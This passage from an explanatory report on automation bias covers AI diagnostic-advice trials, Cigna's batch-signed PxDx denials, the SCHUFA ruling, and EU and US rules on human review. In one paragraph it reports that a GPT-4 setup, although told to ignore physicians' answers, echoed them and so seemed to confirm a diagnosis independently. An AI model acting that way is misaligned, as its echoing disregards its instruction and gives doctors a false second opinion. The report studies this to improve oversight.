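The same study gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the disease in a photograph without a list of options. Wrong explanations did not mislead them in the same way. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that they did best with a prediction alone. Xu suggests that clinicians check an explanation against what they already know, whereas other people use it to form their opinion.

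That account is reasonable, but the physicians may also have seemed resistant because there were few correct answers for wrong advice to overturn. Working alone, they put the correct disease first in only 11.5% of cases. A task that they usually got right would have tested their resistance better.

Sánchez, like Drapeau, doubts that an explanation reliably reflects how the model reached its answer. A persuasive explanation can therefore raise trust without helping anyone detect an error. Links to the sources partly avoid this problem, but none of these experiments compared the two.

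### Forming a judgement before seeing the advice

Xu and colleagues also randomly assigned participants either to diagnose each image before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion from the start. Both groups made two decisions per image, so that neither would do better just by having a second try. When the AI was wrong, both physicians and members of the public did worse if they had seen its suggestion from the start. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred especially strongly when a language model's explanation came first.

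A 2026 trial appears to conflict with this evidence. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues had 70 American physicians work through written cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the physician's. Physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%. Those who wrote their own answer first scored 75% before using the AI and 82% after seeing its analysis. The 3-point difference between the groups' final scores could be chance, but physicians who saw the AI first did clearly better on the final diagnosis and next steps, by 8.9 points.

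The two results are compatible. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI alone scored close to 90%, so physicians who gave its advice more weight usually benefited. In the skin study, the harm appeared in the cases where the AI was wrong. The order of judgment and advice therefore seems to change how much influence the advice has. Judging first protects people from bad advice but may also reduce the benefit of good advice. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

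Judging first also helps a regulated record, because it leaves evidence of what the person thought before seeing the advice. If doctors see the suggestion from the start, nobody can tell which of their answers it changed. In the cases where physicians answered first, Everett and colleagues could see that scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose after the advice in 52 and fell in 12. A hospital that saved doctors' first answers could make a similar count in routine work once it knew the correct diagnoses.

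The first answer must stay hidden from the AI, however. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the chat with the case, and the AI's analysis, which was supposed to be independent, tended to repeat them. The AI had been instructed to disregard the physician's answer, but in a sample of 58 cases, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them, compared with 3% when it had not. A doctor might mistake this repetition for a second opinion that confirms the diagnosis. Osei's change-control application should therefore have the AI generate its impact items without seeing her list, and compare the two lists afterwards.

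Physicians who wrote an answer first also spent longer on each case, averaging 688 seconds compared with 631 for those who saw the AI first. That difference could be due to chance, but it grew to 92 seconds when the researchers left out six participants who had not followed the instructions. Doctors can spend an extra minute and a half on a difficult diagnosis, but not on every line of a problem list. Zewe reports that the skin researchers suggest a compromise in which the user gives a hypothesis and the AI then proposes other conditions to consider. This keeps the doctor's first opinion independent while using the software to look for omissions.

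### Warning signals

The Lahore team tested another remedy in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). They gave 72 physicians trained in AI six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. This time both groups received the faulty advice, but one group also saw two warnings when they opened it. The first showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, and the second rated the particular recommendation with a number and a traffic light.

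Three language models from different families produced the ratings, and the software averaged them. Syfrah's *NCT07328815* (2026), a copy of the trial's registration, gives the rules for the colours. Suppose ChatGPT's accuracy on the standard tests is 90%:

| Ratings from the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 95%, 90%, 70% | 85% | Red, because the average is below 90% |
| 100%, 95%, 90% | 95% | Orange, because it is at least 90% but below 100% |
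| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. If the warnings did not affect scores on the three sound cases, they raised scores on the faulty ones by about 15 points. That would be roughly half the estimated loss from faulty advice in the first Lahore trial, though the two trials used different models and participants.

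This is the most direct evidence in these studies that a change to the screen can reduce the harm from planted errors. A general warning about AI applies equally to good and bad advice, but a rating can direct the doctor's attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. However, the 7.6 points are an average over sound and faulty recommendations. The physicians might have rejected more bad advice and kept all the good advice, or they might have rejected some good advice because of unnecessary orange and red lights. Telling which happened would require separate scores for sound and faulty recommendations. The trial also can't show whether the accuracy figure or the traffic light helped, because every physician in the warning group saw both.

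Planted errors may be unusually easy for other models to detect. The researchers altered ChatGPT's recommendations, so there was no reason to expect the three rating models to make the same mistakes. In ordinary use, models that learned from similar text may well miss the same error and rate a wrong recommendation green. A doctor would then see four models apparently agreeing on it. Before relying on such a signal, a hospital should measure how often green recommendations are wrong and whether its doctors still check them.

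The signal also works only when there is a recommendation to rate. The AI had not marked the cancers that the Nottingham readers overlooked, so a coloured light beside its marks would not have drawn attention to them. A second model would have to examine the whole image and flag what the first missed.

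## Approval in name only: Cigna's batch-signed denials and the SCHUFA ruling

Unlike the doctors in these experiments, who read about the patient before deciding, doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly rejected claims for tests without opening the patient's file. They used a claims system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". ProPublica described the system in March 2023, in an investigation with The Capitol Forum that drew on internal documents and interviews with former staff.

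### Fifty denials at a time

Many American states require an insurer's doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Typically a nurse screens the claim first, and then the doctor, called a "medical director", reviews it. Former executives told ProPublica that processing a denial this way can cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna spent less by paying for a cheap test than by denying the claim.

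For its PxDx system, Cigna drew up a list of tests and treatments, with the diagnoses for which it considered each one acceptable. Software compares incoming claims with the list and flags mismatches for denial. According to former employees, medical directors then signed these denials in batches without seeing any patient records. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

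The system is more than a decade old and much simpler than a language model. In its formal answer to a lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". The case is still informative about human review of AI, because a doctor can approve the output of a simple list as uncritically as that of a chatbot.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, had bone pain, and his doctor suspected a vitamin D deficiency. A blood test confirmed it. Cigna sent a letter signed by a medical director refusing to pay the $350 bill on the grounds that the test was not "medically necessary". When he appealed, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because his records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency, though he could hardly have documented one without a test. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna eventually paid.

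### What the counts show that a signature does not

ProPublica reports that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through PxDx in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That is about 100 hours of work for all the doctors combined. A doctor who spent one minute on a batch of 50 claims would produce the same average, so the figure doesn't show that anyone looked at each claim individually.

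Cigna disputes the 1.2-second figure, but the number of denials per doctor separately limits how long each review could have taken. According to an internal spreadsheet, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in January and February 2022. A full-time employee works about 336 hours in two months, which would leave ten seconds per claim even if the doctor did nothing else. Five minutes per claim would have taken about 10,000 hours, or five years of full-time work.

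Two other directors handled more than 80,000 and 63,000 PxDx denials in two months, so three people account for most of the total. Former Cigna doctors confirmed to ProPublica that the spreadsheet's figures represent denials. Cigna did not respond to detailed questions about the figures.

Van Terheyden's letter carried the name of a qualified doctor, so nobody could have learned this from it. The only way to find out is to count how many denials each doctor signed and how quickly. Cigna had these counts and sent its medical directors monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared PxDx cases.

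Batch size gives an auditor information that average time per claim doesn't. Suppose a doctor approves 50 claims in ten minutes, an average of 12 seconds each. If the doctor approved each claim separately, an auditor could see whether the complicated ones took longer. If the doctor approved the whole batch with one click, the auditor would have only a single time for all 50 decisions. Batch approval also makes it easier to agree than to disagree, because the doctor has to single out a claim to treat it differently.

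### Cigna's reply

Cigna told ProPublica that its reporting was "biased and incomplete". The company said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also pointed out that the reviews happen after treatment, so a denial affects who pays and doesn't stop the patient from receiving care. Hilton, in *Plaintiff drops out of lawsuit accusing Cigna of improperly rejecting claims*, quotes a company statement that only "a small subset" of services goes through PxDx.

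Cigna gave a fuller account in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing in which both sides set out their positions. Cigna says its medical directors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and approve the denial if they agree. It says they can work quickly because the company has already based its coverage policies on published research. Cigna calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but does not give another.

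This defence has some force. If the only question is whether a diagnosis code appears on a list, a computer can check that more reliably than a doctor, who has little to add. Fifty claims for the same test with the same missing code might reasonably get the same decision. But medical necessity can depend on facts about the patient that no code captures, and van Terheyden's denial was overturned after someone read his record. A doctor who checks only the codes is doing the same check as the software and will usually make the same mistakes.

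Patients can appeal, but Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% would. If 10% of 300,000 denials were wrong, and patients appealed right and wrong denials equally often, only 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong denials would be reviewed again. ProPublica reported that Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers, in a letter to Cigna about PxDx, cited an overturn rate of about 80% for certain prior-authorisation denials. That doesn't establish an error rate for PxDx, because prior authorisation happens before treatment, and people tend to appeal the denials they are most likely to reverse.

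### The lawsuit

Cigna members sued in federal court in California in July 2023. The main ruling so far is the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). On a motion to dismiss, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' allegations are true and asks whether the alleged conduct would break the law, so the ruling does not establish what Cigna's doctors did.

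The plaintiffs' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors used PxDx. The judge rejected that reading, which would let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that it conflicted with the plan's plain language, even under the standard of interpretation most generous to Cigna. He also found that doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

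Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for the unpaid benefits because they had not identified plan terms that entitled them to payment. He also ruled that three of the six plaintiffs could not challenge PxDx. A Cigna medical officer had stated that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter to the patient and the provider, and that no such letters existed for those three, who had no evidence to the contrary. Their right to challenge the software therefore depended on a record of whether it had handled their claims. If an insurer kept no such record, few patients could prove that the software had handled theirs.

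The case is now much narrower. Another plaintiff left under the *Joint Stipulation* (2026) of 12 August, leaving two. They want to represent everyone whose claims Cigna denied through PxDx, but the court must first certify a class. According to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. The parties proposed to finish their arguments about the class in March 2027, and the trial date is 30 November 2027. A similar case in Connecticut shares much of the evidence. If either case reaches trial, those documents could settle how long the doctors really spent reviewing claims.

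### A credit score as a decision

Cigna employed both the doctors and the people who built the list. In many industries, though, one company produces the suggestion and another acts on it, and each can then say the other is responsible. The European Union's highest court ruled on such an arrangement in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that sells banks and other companies scores predicting whether a person will repay a debt.

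A lender had refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added, much as a vendor of advisory software would, that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

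Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions about people that are "based solely on automated processing". In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the judges identified three conditions for the article to apply and found that a SCHUFA score could meet all of them:

1. There must be a decision. The GDPR does not define the word, and the court read it broadly enough to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.
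2. The decision must rest solely on automated processing. SCHUFA's software calculated the score from personal data without human judgement.
3. The decision must have legal effects on the person or affect them similarly significantly. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases.

The score itself is therefore an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract.

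The judges were also worried about a gap in the law. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, OQ could ask SCHUFA to explain her score, and SCHUFA would reply that it had decided nothing. She could then ask the bank, which would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. Treating the score as the decision puts the duty to explain it on SCHUFA, which knows how it was calculated.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff followed the score almost every time. The article is right about the result, but the court reached it by asking whether a human had helped to produce the score, and none had. It did not examine how bank employees reviewed applications.

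The ruling does not ban credit scores outright. A company may make an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result. The court left the German judges to decide whether German law validly authorised SCHUFA's scoring.

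### When a vendor calls its output advisory

After this ruling, a vendor can't avoid Article 22 just by labelling its output as advice. Whether the article applies depends on how customers use the output, which the vendor may not know. Boardman and Lölfing, in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, explain that the credit agency must comply when lenders rely heavily on its scores.

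To judge its position under the SCHUFA ruling, a vendor needs to know how often a low score leads to refusal, rather than how often decisions agree with the score overall. In an invented example, a bank receives 10,000 loan applications. The score is too low in 1,000 of them, and the bank refuses 980 of those. It also refuses 2,700 of the other 9,000, mostly because the applicants' incomes are too low. An applicant with a low score therefore has a 98% chance of refusal, which resembles the German court's finding. The bank's decisions agree with the score in only 73% of all cases, which could make its judgement look independent. A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of how well people review suggestions, but under the SCHUFA ruling it can help to show that the suggestion was the decision.

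German courts have since disagreed about what counts as drawing strongly on a score. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a 2024 Leipzig regional court judgment that required only an abstract risk that the score would determine the outcome. Another court awarded €3,000 in damages, partly because companies that handle large numbers of routine contracts very rarely accept a customer with a negative SCHUFA result. In 2025, higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich rejected the claim that the score had played a determining role. In Austria, the data protection authority decided in September 2025 that the credit agency KSV1870 had used fully automated scoring unlawfully, according to PPC Land.

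Germany's Federal Court of Justice took up a related question in June 2026. According to Ad Hoc News, the judges' preliminary view was that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making. They scheduled their ruling for 21 October, and a vendor should check it before relying on any lower-court decision.

People can at least demand better explanations. In February 2025 the EU court strengthened their right to one in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria, as Taylor Wessing (2025) notes. A court in Wiesbaden then required an explanation that lets people understand which of their data influenced a SCHUFA score, PPC Land reports. AI vendors are now less able to rely on the arguments that the customer makes the final decision or that their method is a trade secret.

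In guidelines from 2018, before the SCHUFA ruling, Europe's data protection authorities warned companies against "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A bank clerk who sees only a score and a "refuse" button would fail that test, no matter how long the review took. Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 similarly treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved.

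Article 22 covers decisions about people, so it doesn't apply to Osei's impact items for a sterilising filter. It could cover a score that ranks patients for an appointment if a clinic almost always followed the ranking.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capabilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, ignore or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, particularly when the system provides information or recommendations for a decision that people will make.

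Article 14 is unusual in naming the problem, but a supplier could try to satisfy it with a warning in the manual and an override button. The experiments with doctors give little reason to think that general awareness is enough, and the article does not require anyone to measure how many errors reviewers catch. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A doctor who has to clear 60,000 claims a month may be competent and have full authority, but hardly has the support to review them.

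None of this applies yet. The original date for most high-risk systems was 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it a few days beforehand through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which Cooley identifies as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Rules apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment, education and access to essential services | 2 December 2027 |
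| AI built into products under EU product-safety law | 2 August 2028 |

Credit scoring belongs to the first group, as the Luxembourg business federation FEDIL confirms. SCHUFA's customers therefore have to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR now and with the AI Act's oversight rules in a year.

A European version of PxDx might not be subject to Article 14. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes pricing and risk assessment in health insurance, but it does not mention a private insurer's decisions on individual claims. The Act is also not meant to cover software that only carries out rules written by people, and PxDx, with its list of tests and matching diagnoses, could fairly be described that way.

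### Who may deny a claim in the United States

American states regulate the decision more directly. California's Health and Safety Code has long allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, to issue denials based on medical necessity. The plaintiffs in the Cigna case rely on this provision, which specifies who must make the decision but includes little about how they must make it.

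California filled part of that gap with Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025. An AI system or other software tool may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A qualified professional must make that decision after considering the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's individual circumstances and, where applicable, their clinical history. State regulators may inspect the software. The law covers algorithms as well as AI, so Cigna's objection to the word "algorithm" would probably not help it much.

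PxDx, as Cigna describes it, would be hard to reconcile with the new law. The company says its doctors review codes, the coverage policy and basic information from the claim, but does not say that they read the patient's history. It could argue that the history is not "applicable" to a routine test. Van Terheyden's case is a good counterexample, because facts in his medical record justified his test.

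Several other states were considering laws on AI in coverage decisions when the insurance broker NFP wrote about the Cigna ruling in 2025. Arizona has since required a medical director to review each medical-necessity denial individually, using independent medical judgement, which comes close to prohibiting batch approval. An older Maryland law requires company doctors to be objective and flexible in each case. The state's insurance regulator told ProPublica that doctors would find it hard to comply if they were "truly rubber-stamping the output of the matching software".

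However, many big employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves and hire an insurer only to process the claims, and federal law largely shields these plans from state insurance rules. Members may have to rely on the promises in their plan documents, which is why the sentence about medical directors matters so much in the Cigna case.

### Checking the rules from system logs

An inspector with access to an organisation's logs could test part of each rule:

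| Rule | What logs can show | What they can't show |
|---|---|---|
| California's older rule on who may deny | Whether a licensed doctor signed, and how many denials that doctor signed per hour | Whether the doctor evaluated the clinical issues |
| Senate Bill 1120 | Whether the doctor opened the patient's history before deciding | Whether the doctor considered it |
| Article 22 of the GDPR after SCHUFA | How often a low score led to a refusal | Whether staff felt free to disagree with the score |
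| Article 14 of the AI Act | Whether an override function exists and how often people use it | Whether people remain aware of automation bias |

Logs are much better evidence that a review did not happen than that it did. If a doctor never opened the file, or signed 121,000 denials in two months, the doctor did not review each case individually. But if the file stayed open for six minutes, the doctor may have read it or may have been doing something else.

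The SCHUFA test is the easiest to check because it concerns outcomes, but checking it requires combining the agency's scores with the bank's records of what happened to the applications. A vendor could contractually require customers to report how often they depart from its recommendation.

For the other rules, an insurer's software would have to record when the doctor opened each document, when the doctor decided, and the size of any batch the approval was part of. The AI Act does not clearly require this. High-risk systems must log events automatically, but the Act specifically requires logs to identify the human reviewers only for certain biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces at a distance. A lender could comply with the logging rules without recording how long anyone spent on an application.

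None of these laws sets a minimum review time, and a fixed minimum would be easy to satisfy without reading the file. If the software made doctors wait 60 seconds before signing, some would spend the time answering email. An inspector would learn more by comparing review time with the length of the file. A doctor who spends 40 seconds on both a two-line claim and an eighty-page record is probably not reading the record. The inspector can also look for sudden changes, such as a reviewer who doubles in speed in the last week of every month, when the scorecard is due.

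Checking whether the decisions were right requires someone to decide a sample of the cases again. An insurer could pick 300 denials at random from 300,000 and give the full records to doctors who don't know the original result. If they found 30 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%, or roughly 21,000 to 42,000 wrong denials. At a few hundred dollars per case, the review would cost about $100,000. By ProPublica's account, Cigna expected to save $2.4 million a year from adding a single nerve test to the PxDx list.
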